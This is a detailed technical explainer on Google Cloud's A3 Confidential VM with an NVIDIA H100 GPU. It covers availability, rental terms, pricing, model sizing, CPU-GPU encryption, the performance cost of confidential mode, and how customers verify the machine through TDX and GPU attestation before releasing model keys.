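# Google Cloud Confidential A3 VMs: confidential computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs

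## What the A3 Confidential VM is and how it can be rented

Organisations routinely encrypt cloud data in storage and in transit, but processors normally work on unencrypted data. An AI model, for example, has to decode its input before processing it (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). During processing, the data is readable in the memory of the cloud provider's computer, and whoever controls that computer can in principle copy it. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during processing. The A3 Confidential VM is a machine that customers can rent from Google Cloud to do this for AI work. It has one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for training and running AI models, and both the GPU and the main processor (CPU) keep the customer's code and data hidden from Google while they work.

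Cloud providers mostly rent out virtual machines (VMs). Each VM behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and several may share one physical host. The hypervisor, host software controlled by the provider, starts the VMs, divides the hardware among them and keeps them apart. Ordinarily it can also read their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by using hardware to isolate an area so that the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs inside. On the A3 Confidential VM, Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) provides the TEE on the CPU by encrypting and isolating the whole VM. The H100's confidential-computing (CC) mode provides the TEE on the GPU and encrypts traffic between the GPU and CPU. Customers cannot see these protections from outside, so the hardware produces attestation, which is signed evidence of the machine's hardware and the firmware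 and software it is running.

The model itself is often the thing worth stealing, because anyone who copies its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it.

The design treats the hypervisor and other host software, the provider's administrators, and other customers whose VMs share the hardware as untrusted. *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security* (Young and Lugani, 2024) lists privileged administrators and cloud operators among those whom Google's TDX machines keep out. The customer still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, who designed the chips, and its own software inside the VM. The design also doesn't guarantee that the VM will keep running, since the hypervisor still controls when it gets processor time and Google can stop it. The TEE is meant to ensure that stopping a VM doesn't expose its data. Interruptions are routine on this product because the rental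 terms provide for them.

### From announcement to general availability

Google has rented out confidential VMs without GPUs since 2020, at first on AMD processors, according to Google Cloud's release notes. It announced a GPU version on 10 April 2024 at Google Cloud Next, its annual conference. In *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*, Lugani and Porter (2024) said the VMs would be offered on the A3 series, with a private preview later that year. In June, Google was still collecting names through an interest form.

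Google dates the start of the preview to October 2024 in a note it later added to its 2024 posts, but to 25 April 2025 in the release notes. The first date probably marks a closed trial for customers who had signed up and the second an open one, though Google does not say so. On 27 March 2025, Huang (2025) announced in *Ubuntu Confidential VMs Now Available on Google Cloud A3* that Canonical's Ubuntu Linux ran on the machine. The machine left testing and reached what Google calls "general availability" on 31 July 2025.

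The released machine has a single GPU, fewer than the announcement suggested. Lugani and Porter wrote of H100s with "NVIDIA HGX Protected PCIe", a mode for securing the whole of an HGX, NVIDIA's board for several GPUs. Google has not added a larger machine since. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, as it stood in September 2026, lists the single-GPU type as the only confidential A3 machine, and the release notes up to 2 September 2026 mention no other.

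### What the customer rents

Google sells the machine under the type name a3-highgpu-1g. The CPU is a fourth-generation Intel Xeon, code-named Sapphire Rapids. CloudOptimo's *a3 highgpu 1g vs a3 highgpu 4g*, a third-party price comparison, lists 26 virtual CPUs, 234 GiB of main memory (about 251 GB), and one H100 with 80 GB of its own memory. Google also sells this type without the confidential features, but a customer cannot convert an existing VM to a confidential one and has to create a new VM instead.

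With TDX on this machine type, Google Cloud also doesn't support local solid-state disks or Hyperdisk Extreme, its fastest network disk. Each time a machine starts, it therefore has to load a model's weights from a slower disk or over the network. Machines with more memory also take longer to start and shut down.

At general availability, Google offered the machine in three zones (a zone is a separately run part of a cloud region): europe-west4-c in the Netherlands, us-central1-a in Iowa and us-east5-a in Columbus, Ohio. The list was the same in September 2026, so customers whose data must stay in Asia or Germany can't use an A3 Confidential VM for that data.

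The rental terms are probably the biggest practical restriction. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, there are two ways to get the machine:

- **Spot** machines run on spare capacity at a discount, and Google can take them back at any time.
- **Flex-start** machines start when capacity turns up. The customer sets a run time of between 600 and 604,800 seconds, that is, from ten minutes to seven days, and the machine ends when the time is up.

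Customers cannot rent the A3 Confidential VM on demand or reserve capacity in advance. The VM shuts down when Google services its physical host. Many cloud VMs avoid a shutdown through live migration, in which the provider moves a running VM to another host, but VMs with GPUs cannot be moved this way.

Most of these restrictions also apply without confidential computing. According to Google Cloud's *Create an A3 High or A2 instance*, every A3 High machine with fewer than eight GPUs must be rented as Spot or flex-start, whether or not it is confidential. An ordinary customer can avoid this rule by renting the eight-GPU machine, but a customer who needs confidential computing cannot. A company that wants a private chatbot to run around the clock would need several A3 Confidential VMs, software to replace each one when it shuts down, and a way to check each new machine before sending it the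 model's weights. The terms matter much less for batch work, such as running sensitive medical records through a model overnight.

On this machine, Google supports Ubuntu 22.04 and a TDX build of Container-Optimized OS, its own slimmed-down Linux. Other images may be labeled as working with TDX, but Google does not support them with the GPU. On Ubuntu, Google instructs customers to start the machine, install NVIDIA's driver (it recommends version 580 or later), turn on the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions for the driver, set the driver to stay loaded, and restart. The driver has its secure connection to the GPU only after these steps. Young and Lugani write in *From clicks to clusters*, Google's post on general availability, that most AI programs need no changes.

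### Price

The customer pays the normal price of the machine plus a surcharge for confidentiality. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* breaks the surcharge down by virtual CPU, by GiB of memory and by GPU. For a Spot machine of this size the sum per hour is

26 × $0.00102 + 234 × $0.0000888 + $0.39186 ≈ $0.44,

and nearly nine-tenths of it is for the GPU. The flex-start rates come to about $0.51 an hour, or $86 for a full seven-day run.

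The price of the underlying machine is harder to determine, because Spot prices can change every 30 days. CloudOptimo puts the on-demand price in Iowa at $8,076 a month, or about $11.06 an hour. Nobody can rent the confidential machine at that rate, but Google sets its Spot prices 60 to 91 per cent below on-demand. That would put the machine at $1.00 to $4.43 an hour without the confidential surcharge, and roughly $1.40 to $4.90 with it. The surcharge adds a tenth to the bill at the top of the range and more than 40 per cent at the bottom, if it stays the same when the machine's price falls.

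### Which models fit

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the GPU's own memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common choice, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB, which fits on the H100 and leaves about 20 GB for the text the model is working on. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB and does not fit.

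Storing the weights at 8 bits shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 70 GB, which just fits on the GPU but leaves little room for long documents or many users at once. Storing them at 4 bits takes 35 GB but may make its answers worse. The CPU's protected memory could hold the full 140 GB, but a large part of the weights would then have to cross the encrypted link to the GPU repeatedly during text generation, which is slow.

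Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A standard recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPU has to hold the weights, their gradients and the running averages the optimizer uses to update the weights. At that rate, 80 GB is enough to train all the weights of a model with about five billion parameters. Google advertises the machine for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. For larger models, that in practice means methods that train only a small set of added weights.

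Frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers, are too large for the A3 Confidential VM. Developers mostly keep the sizes secret, but a model with one trillion parameters would need 1,000 GB even at 8 bits per parameter, or thirteen H100s for the weights alone. A customer cannot rent thirteen of the VMs and combine them, because Google does not support joining confidential GPU machines into a cluster. The VM suits small and medium-sized models, such as open-weight models that a hospital or bank runs on private data, or a specialised model that its owner wants to keep secret.

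### Running it through Kubernetes or Confidential Space

Google also offers the machine inside two of its other services. Confidential GKE Nodes are confidential VMs managed by Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). Kubernetes is widely used software that spreads programs over a group of machines and restarts them when a machine fails, which is useful when every machine is temporary. The H100 version became generally available at the same time as the VM itself, in the standard service and in Autopilot, where Google manages the machines.

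On a plain A3 Confidential VM, the customer's own administrators can log in and see everything inside, so it does not help two hospitals that want to train a model on their joint records without showing them to each other. Confidential Space also shuts out the operator of the environment, as *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI* (Lugani and Haridas, 2025) explains, and only a program that the parties have authorised gets the data. Its support for the H100 came later than the VM itself. It was "coming soon" in May 2025 and in preview when the VM became generally available. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced the general availability of this support on 23 June 2026.

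### Newer confidential machines at Google

Since August 2026 the A3 Confidential VM has had a sibling that is much easier to rent, the confidential version of Google's G4 machine.

| | A3 Confidential VM | Confidential G4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type | a3-highgpu-1g | g4-standard-48 |
| GPU | one NVIDIA H100, 80 GB | one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell), 96 GB |
| CPU | Intel Sapphire Rapids | AMD EPYC Turin |
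| CPU protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV |
| Generally available | 31 July 2025 | 7 August 2026 |
| Rental | Spot, flex-start | on-demand, reservations, Spot, flex-start |
| Zones, September 2026 | 3 | 36 |

The G4 is clearly the better choice for a service that has to stay up, but its 96 GB of GPU memory is still too small for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Its CPU protection is also weaker than the A3's. The G4 uses plain AMD SEV, which encrypts a VM's memory but lacks the integrity protection that AMD added in SEV-SNP. That protection guards against a malicious hypervisor, which might rearrange memory or replace current data with old data. Lugani and Porter credit both SEV-SNP and Intel TDX with integrity protection. A customer who mainly fears a curious administrator may not mind the difference, but one who fears an actively hostile host has a reason to accept the A3's rental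 terms.

Google also runs confidential hardware that is not on this list. According to Lugani and Narjala, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud. Other customers cannot select that combination from the published machine types.

The most likely way past the size limit is Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a confidential version, the TPU 8tx, on 9 November 2026. AMD, whose processors host it, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Google is aiming it at governments and regulated companies that want to run frontier or proprietary models on their most sensitive data, a job the A3 Confidential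 VM is too small for. Each chip has 216 GB of memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, so one could hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits with 76 GB to spare. Select customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres.

It is too early to say how well the TPU 8tx protects data. In mid-November 2026, key details of its security were still unpublished, as TechRadar noted, and Google's documentation ruled out attaching TPUs to Confidential VMs.

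## How data is protected between the CPU and the GPU, and what that costs in speed

Data travels between the VM's protected memory and the H100's over PCIe, the connection that links a CPU to its devices. The host can observe or tamper with this traffic, so the driver and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other. Most of the slowdown for customers comes from these transfers.

### From the VM to the GPU and back

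If a hospital runs a language model on an A3 Confidential VM to process patient records, the records start in the VM's main memory. TDX gives each VM its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never gets, and circuits in the CPU encrypt whatever the VM writes to its private memory. TDX also stops devices, including the GPU, from reading that memory. A disk or network card can still work because it only has to carry encrypted data, but a GPU needs the records in readable form to compute on them.

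NVIDIA publishes only part of the design that protects data between the CPU and the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

The GPU first has to start in a trustworthy state. The card stores CC mode as a setting, and a change takes effect at the next reset. At start-up, a small security processor on the chip runs only after its own firmware passes a signature check. The driver in the VM supplies the firmware for a second processor, which manages the GPU. The security processor lets that firmware run only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature, so a host cannot substitute an altered version.

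The driver and the GPU then set up a shared master secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Each side sends a number computed from a private one, then combines its own private number with the number it receives to get the same secret. The host relays these messages but cannot work out the secret. To pose as the GPU, it would need the private key behind the GPU's certificate, which the next section covers.

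The two sides derive a separate key from the master secret for each channel and direction. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100, 32 of them for the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move bulk data. Unloading the driver destroys the keys, and the GPU accepts a new session only after a reset that wipes it, so Google tells customers to keep the driver loaded.

The hospital's records can now cross:

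1. The driver encrypts them inside the VM's private memory with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, and a 256-bit key. The cipher also produces a tag, a short code that depends on the key and the encrypted data.
2. The driver places the encrypted records and the tag in the bounce buffer, a part of main memory that the VM shares with the GPU. The host can read this memory too, but finds only encrypted data there.
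3. A copy engine fetches the data, decrypts it into protected GPU memory and computes the tag again. If the host has changed anything, the tags differ and the transfer fails.
4. The GPU runs the model on the readable records.
5. A copy engine encrypts the results with the key for the opposite direction and puts them in the bounce buffer. The driver checks them and decrypts them into the VM's private memory.

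A hostile host could also save a valid encrypted message and resend it later. To prevent this, both ends keep a counter that increases with every message and is used in the encryption. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number sent with the message, so an old message fails the tag check.

Normally, the host can read the GPU's memory directly over PCIe and change the GPU's settings through its control registers. In CC mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected memory and from most registers. The GPU also switches off its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

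The H100 does not encrypt data in its own memory, so the patient records and the model weights are readable there. The firewall protects them, as does the packaging, which puts the memory chips in the same sealed unit as the processor. Leaving the data unencrypted lets the GPU compute at nearly full speed, but someone who can take the package apart might be able to read it. NVIDIA puts that attack outside the design's scope.

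### What outside researchers could and could not confirm

Gu and colleagues tested these protections on a server with AMD processors, whereas Google's machine uses Intel ones, and with older NVIDIA drivers than Google now recommends. Their findings concern the H100 and its driver more than the CPU, so they probably also apply to the A3 Confidential VM, though newer drivers may have fixed some of the problems.

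Researchers tested the firewall with a program that read the GPU's whole 16 MB register space from the host in four-byte fields. With CC mode off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a value other than zero, and most of the others returned an error. With CC mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 fields still gave the host a value. The host needs some access to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not documented what these fields do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them is a risk.

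They also found readable information in the shared memory, although Young and Lugani describe all communication between the CPU and GPU as encrypted. The contents of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's management processor were encrypted, but the labels around them, such as sequence numbers and the markers showing which command comes next, were not. A host could use these labels to follow the GPU's activity and sometimes to guess the type of command. By changing the markers, it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The signal that reports a finished memory wipe was also unprotected, and the time a transfer took revealed something about its size.

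None of these findings exposed user data or model weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes in its slides that the technology "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". It recommends encrypting the labels too and hiding the timing differences.

The biggest unknown is CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to access the GPU. The weights and the patient records pass through it, and the relevant parts are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the expected keys and call encryption functions, but they could not check that it protects everything it sends. They therefore rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper mentions no reply.

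### How much speed the protection costs

The most relevant speed test comes from Anonym, a part of Mozilla. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two language models on the a3-highgpu-1g in Iowa, with and without confidential computing. The tests measured output in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

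| Model | Ordinary, tokens per second | Confidential, tokens per second | Speed lost | Extra machines for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 993.80 | 820.31 | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Wang and colleagues report the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent of the confidential speed. The gaps are smaller as percentages of the ordinary speed, but the paper's percentages are the ones needed to work out how many machines to rent. A service that keeps ten ordinary machines fully busy would need twelve confidential ones for Mistral-7B and thirteen for Qwen3-30B-A3B, after rounding up. Including Google's surcharge, the same output would cost roughly 30 to 75 per cent more than on ordinary Spot machines, depending on the model and the Spot price.

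The test also showed long delays, which are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second and Qwen3-30B-A3B five. In a second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, even the ordinary machine finished only about 1.5 requests per second with Mistral-7B and 1.0 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first test therefore seems to have sent several times more requests than the machine could handle. With Mistral-7B, the average time to first token was 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, most of it probably spent waiting in a queue. The speeds in the table are still useful because they measure how much the machine can produce under full load.

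The second test is a better guide to waiting times. The median request took 12 to 16 per cent longer in confidential mode with Mistral-7B and about 9 per cent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen figure excludes the run with 32 simultaneous requests, where the confidential machine had reached its limit and the ordinary one had not. At that load, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. A customer who plans from tests at light load could reach this limit unexpectedly.

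The benchmark's setup differed slightly from what Google would recommend for sensitive data. Secure Boot, which lets a VM start only signed system software, was off, and the VM ran Ubuntu 24.04, which is not on Google's list of operating systems for this machine. Neither difference is likely to have changed the speeds much. The benchmark also covered only two models and did not measure how long each step took.

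### Why some models lose more than others

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the speed loss shrinks as models grow. This seems to contradict the later Mozilla benchmark, in which the larger model lost more. They ran three models on an H100 with 94 GB of memory, one request at a time. The model with 8 billion parameters lost 6.9 per cent of its speed, the one with 14 billion lost 4.6 per cent, and the one with 70 billion lost nothing measurable.

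The time each model takes per token probably explains most of the difference. In the 2024 figures, confidential mode added about 0.55 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 to the 14-billion one. This delay is roughly constant, so it matters less when each token takes longer. The 70-billion-parameter model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so an extra 0.6 milliseconds would not have shown up.

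The model could have run faster. Zhu and colleagues stored its weights at 4 bits, which takes 35 GB, and the GPU can read that much from its own memory in roughly nine milliseconds. The delay probably came from the software that unpacked the weights. A well-tuned model of the same size might lose several per cent of its speed in confidential mode. However, a fixed cost does not fully explain the losses, because the model that Zhu and colleagues tested lost 2.3 per cent on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

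Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 3 billion of 30 billion. It therefore has less to compute per token than Mistral-7B, so the fixed overheads could take up a larger share of its time. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test it, but newer measurements are consistent with it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested models on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPU. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights lost 13.0 per cent of its speed, while a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the same family lost 24.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to mixture-of-experts models making more small transfers.

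The loss in speed therefore depends less on total size than on how often a model's software has to exchange data with the GPU and how much computing the GPU does between exchanges.

### Why small transfers are expensive

Yin and Wang also tested an H200, which is from the same Hopper generation as the H100. CC mode left computing speed almost unchanged but cut the transfer rate from the CPU to the GPU from 55 to 10 GB per second. Large transfers are rare once a model has loaded, because the weights stay on the GPU. But the CPU still has to send instructions and collect the new tokens at every step, and each of these small transfers takes time to set up, however little data it carries.

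Software for running language models usually hides this delay by copying out one set of tokens while the GPU works on the next. CC mode also makes the program wait for the copy to finish and run small copies one at a time instead of in parallel.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending a single command to a B200, another GPU newer than the H100, took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in CC mode. They then simulated one step of text generation, which needed about 181 commands. CC mode raised the time for the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When they used a CUDA graph, which records all the commands in advance and has the GPU replay them as one, the step took 2.50 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.59 in CC mode.

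Researchers disagree about which small messages cause most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown they measured in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to the number of commands. Yin and Wang also tested vLLM, but they traced almost all of the slowdown to six small copies per step and found that the time spent launching commands did not explain it. Both pairs ruled out slower computation on the GPU as the cause.

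### How much of the speed software can recover

SGLang, another program for running language models, lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed on the B200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying of finished tokens to a separate thread, so that the rest of the program no longer had to wait for it, and made some smaller changes. After these changes, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 per cent in their main test and up to 6.5 per cent with some long inputs and outputs. Part of the improvement may come from the switch to a larger model, because a fixed delay slows a larger model proportionally less. But most of it seems to come from the changes, since the separate thread also cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is about the speed without confidential computing.

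Tuning will probably recover less of the lost speed on an A3 VM than on newer GPUs, because the H100 seems to have less to recover. On the B300, Yin and Wang regained 57 per cent of the lost speed by turning off a single vLLM setting, which overlaps copying with computing. The same change made almost no difference on the H200, where CC mode reduced vLLM's speed by 11 per cent, from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second. Using a separate thread for copying raised the H200's speed by 6 to 7 per cent, which would roughly halve the loss. Wang and colleagues report no tuning of this kind, so a well-tuned A3 Confidential VM may run somewhat faster than in their benchmark.

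Tuning of this kind does little for a customer who often switches models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which one H100 switched between three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as requests came in. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without CC mode, so confidential computing reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent. The slowdown came from moving each new set of weights across the encrypted link. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes. A customer who regularly uses several models is therefore better off giving each its own machine.

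Loading speed matters even on a machine with one model, because the rental terms force A3 Confidential VMs to restart often. It can depend heavily on the loading software. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model on a B300 in CC mode. Using eight threads cut this to 57 seconds. They also designed a loader for CC mode that opens several encrypted connections in advance and sends data over them in parallel. It loaded the model in 8.4 seconds.

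## How a customer checks the machine before trusting it

Encryption between the CPU and the GPU protects a customer only if it is switched on. A dishonest host could start an ordinary VM and present it as a confidential one, so the customer should request attestation from the hardware before sending anything secret.

A customer checks an A3 Confidential VM using separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's evidence identifies the VM and the software that started in it, but doesn't cover the GPU. To confirm that an H100 is genuine and runs approved firmware, the customer checks the GPU's evidence, which contains nothing about the VM that uses it. Intel (2026) warns that checking the GPU alone is not enough, because the VM controls what goes to the GPU and sets up the encrypted channel.

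The relying party is whoever decides whether to trust the machine, such as a company that holds the decryption key for its model. It can examine the evidence itself or use a verification service.

### What the CPU's evidence contains

The CPU's evidence is a signed document called the quote. Most of its fields are measurements, which are hashes that change completely if the measured software changes at all. The table combines Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* with the fields that CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) identifies as critical.

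| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | the TDX module, Intel's software that isolates confidential VMs from the host |
| MRTD | the virtual firmware, the first code to run in the VM |
| RTMR[0] | the firmware's configuration, including Secure Boot settings |
| RTMR[1] | the boot loader |
| RTMR[2] | the Linux kernel and the options passed to it |
| RTMR[3] | anything the customer's own software adds |
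| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes chosen by software in the VM |

The TDX module fixes MRTD when it builds the VM. The four RTMR registers can change as more software loads, but only according to this rule, where ∥ means joining two pieces of data:

new value = hash(old value ∥ hash(new data))

Each value depends on everything measured before it, so a tampered kernel cannot erase the record of its own start. The VM also keeps a log of what it measured. A verifier can recompute the values from this log and check whether they match.

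The relying party sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the VM includes it in the quote's REPORTDATA field. An earlier quote would contain a different number, so a matching nonce shows that the quote is new.

An isolated Intel program on the host, the Quoting Enclave, signs the quote with an attestation key. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the CPU certifies this key with a second key derived from secrets fused into the chip, and Intel issues a certificate for the second key. The relying party follows the chain of signatures up to Intel's root certificate and checks that Intel has not revoked any certificate in the chain. It should also reject a VM in debug mode and a host whose Intel components have version numbers that predate important security fixes.

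Valid signatures show that the measurements are real, but the relying party still needs to know which values to expect. Google publishes signed values for MRTD. Intel notes that cloud providers supply no values for the kernel, so customers have to collect their own from a machine they know to be good. CENSUS, a Greek security company, showed that customers can calculate some values in advance. It built an Ubuntu image with the kernel and its start-up files in one bundle, and the RTMR[1] value it calculated matched the one in the quote. It did not attempt RTMR[0], which is harder to predict. Kernel updates change the measurements, so the relying party has to keep its list of accepted values up to date.

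A newer option ties the quote to one VM. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that Google puts a hash of the VM's project, zone and ID number into the quote and publishes a register of its TDX hosts. A customer can then detect a quote from somebody else's machine, even if the quote is genuine. The instructions use a machine without a GPU, so A3 customers would need to test whether the check works on their VMs.

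### What the GPU's evidence contains

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, and the device key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues traced the check that follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key through the device, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root. The driver supplies the root certificate, so the verifier replaces it with its own copy in case the driver is compromised.
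2. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. It holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and identifies the firmware and driver versions.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch makes the check fail.
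5. If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to its ready state.

The last step is a separate command that allows the GPU to run workloads, which NVIDIA leaves to the user or the user's management software. CENSUS had to set this state again after every reboot and found that the attestation report does not record it. The setting therefore helps prevent accidental use of an unchecked GPU but cannot prove to an outsider that the GPU was checked.

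The comparison can run locally or on NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result called a token. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote service in its title. The remote service has an advantage when the relying party is outside the VM, because a program inside an unchecked VM could falsely report a pass, but only NVIDIA can sign the token. A model owner can get similar assurance by collecting the raw evidence and checking it on its own computer. Local verification also depends less on the availability of NVIDIA's service, though it still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

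### Why the GPU check does not cover the driver

According to CENSUS, the GPU measures its built-in firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it. Although NVIDIA publishes reference values labelled "driver", the GPU check does not cover the driver itself, which runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it. A tampered driver could load the correct firmware, pass the GPU check and then sabotage the encryption between the CPU and the GPU.

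Secure Boot closes much of this gap. When it is on, the VM loads only GPU drivers signed by the publisher of the Linux distribution. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells customers to enable it when they create the machine. RTMR[0] includes the Secure Boot settings, so a remote relying party can confirm from the quote that Secure Boot was on.

Secure Boot still allows an old driver that has a valid signature but a known flaw, and it does not check ordinary programs. CENSUS recommends adding a Linux feature such as dm-verity, which checks the system disk against a known hash. If the customer passes that hash to the kernel as a start-up option, RTMR[2] covers the hash and therefore every file on the disk, including the driver.

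### An example: releasing the key to a model

Suppose a company wants to run a secret model on an A3 Confidential VM. It stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key on its own server. Before releasing the key, it has to know that the CPU evidence, the GPU evidence and the connection that will carry the key all belong to the same machine.

CENSUS built a scheme for this on Google's A3 preview machines, using a small server program inside the VM. Applied to this example, it works as follows:

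1. The company sends the VM a nonce.
2. The server program creates a new key pair and a certificate. It requests a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA, then returns the quote and the certificate.
3. The company checks the quote's signatures, measurements and nonce, and confirms that the hash matches the certificate.
4. The company opens an encrypted connection to the server program and checks that the program uses the same certificate.
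5. The server program confirms that CC mode is on, runs the GPU check with another nonce and returns NVIDIA's token over this connection.
6. The company verifies the token and compares its contents with its own rules.
7. The company sends the decryption key over the same connection.

The certificate's hash links the two checks. The certificate's private key stays in the VM's protected memory, so the host cannot take over the connection. The GPU evidence does not identify the VM it belongs to, so the company relies on the server program to query the GPU attached to the program's own VM. The company also relies on the program to choose a fresh nonce for that check. The CPU measurements therefore have to cover the server program too, for example by including it in the measured boot image.

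Each step blocks a different attack:

| If the company skips | What could happen |
|---|---|
| the quote's signatures | The host invents a quote for an ordinary VM. |
| the measurements | A genuine TDX machine runs an attacker's software and hands over the key. |
| the nonce | The host replays a quote from before someone changed the software. |
| the certificate's hash | An attacker passes on a real quote from another VM but receives the key itself. |
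| the GPU check | The weights go to a GPU with CC mode off or with unsafe firmware. |
| the revocation check | The company accepts a device whose key NVIDIA or Intel knows to be stolen. |

### Where to keep the key

In this example, the company's server acts as a key broker, checking the machine each time it starts before releasing the key. CENSUS compares this approach with one in which the VM creates and seals its own key. Only that VM can recover the key, and only while its measurements are unchanged.

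A broker can withhold the key the next time a machine requests it if the company finds a flaw or ends a contract, but it cannot take back a key from a machine that is already running. The machine also cannot start its work unless it can reach the broker. A sealed key needs no network connection, but nobody outside the machine can revoke it.

The broker is the better choice on an A3 Confidential VM. Customers replace these machines often, and a key sealed to one VM is useless on the next. Sealing also relies on a virtual security chip (vTPM), which Google Cloud says the host's hypervisor manages, so a customer who seals the key has to trust software that TDX is meant to exclude. The broker's operator should configure it to require both checks, as the sample release policy in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* does.

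### What CENSUS found, and what has changed

CENSUS reported in April 2025 that the checks generally worked as intended, but it listed several weaknesses. Of the four findings that matter most here, two still seem to hold, one was probably wrong from the start, and one is unresolved.

Google has not published the source code of its virtual firmware, and Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* offers only the compiled program and signed measurements. A customer can confirm that a VM runs Google's official firmware but cannot easily tell what that firmware does. In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a thread on Google's community forum, a customer objected that this still requires some trust in the cloud provider. A reply on Google's behalf said that a signed release has at least passed Google's internal controls and is not a special version made to attack one customer.

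Intel lists source code for the TDX module with instructions for a reproducible build from August 2022, and Intel's *tdx-module* states that users can produce a file identical to the official one. CENSUS seems to have missed this when it wrote that outsiders could not rebuild the module to check its measurement. A rebuild may still fail despite the instructions, and the person who wrote Google's forum reply had not yet tried to reproduce the measurement.

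The third weakness is that Intel could in principle sign false evidence. Intel keeps a copy of a secret that it fuses into each CPU, and can use it to derive the key that certifies quotes. CENSUS considers such abuse unlikely and advises customers to check the measurements themselves, but that would not expose a forged quote containing the expected values. The weakness results from how Intel issues its certificates, and nothing in Google's current documentation suggests that the process has changed.

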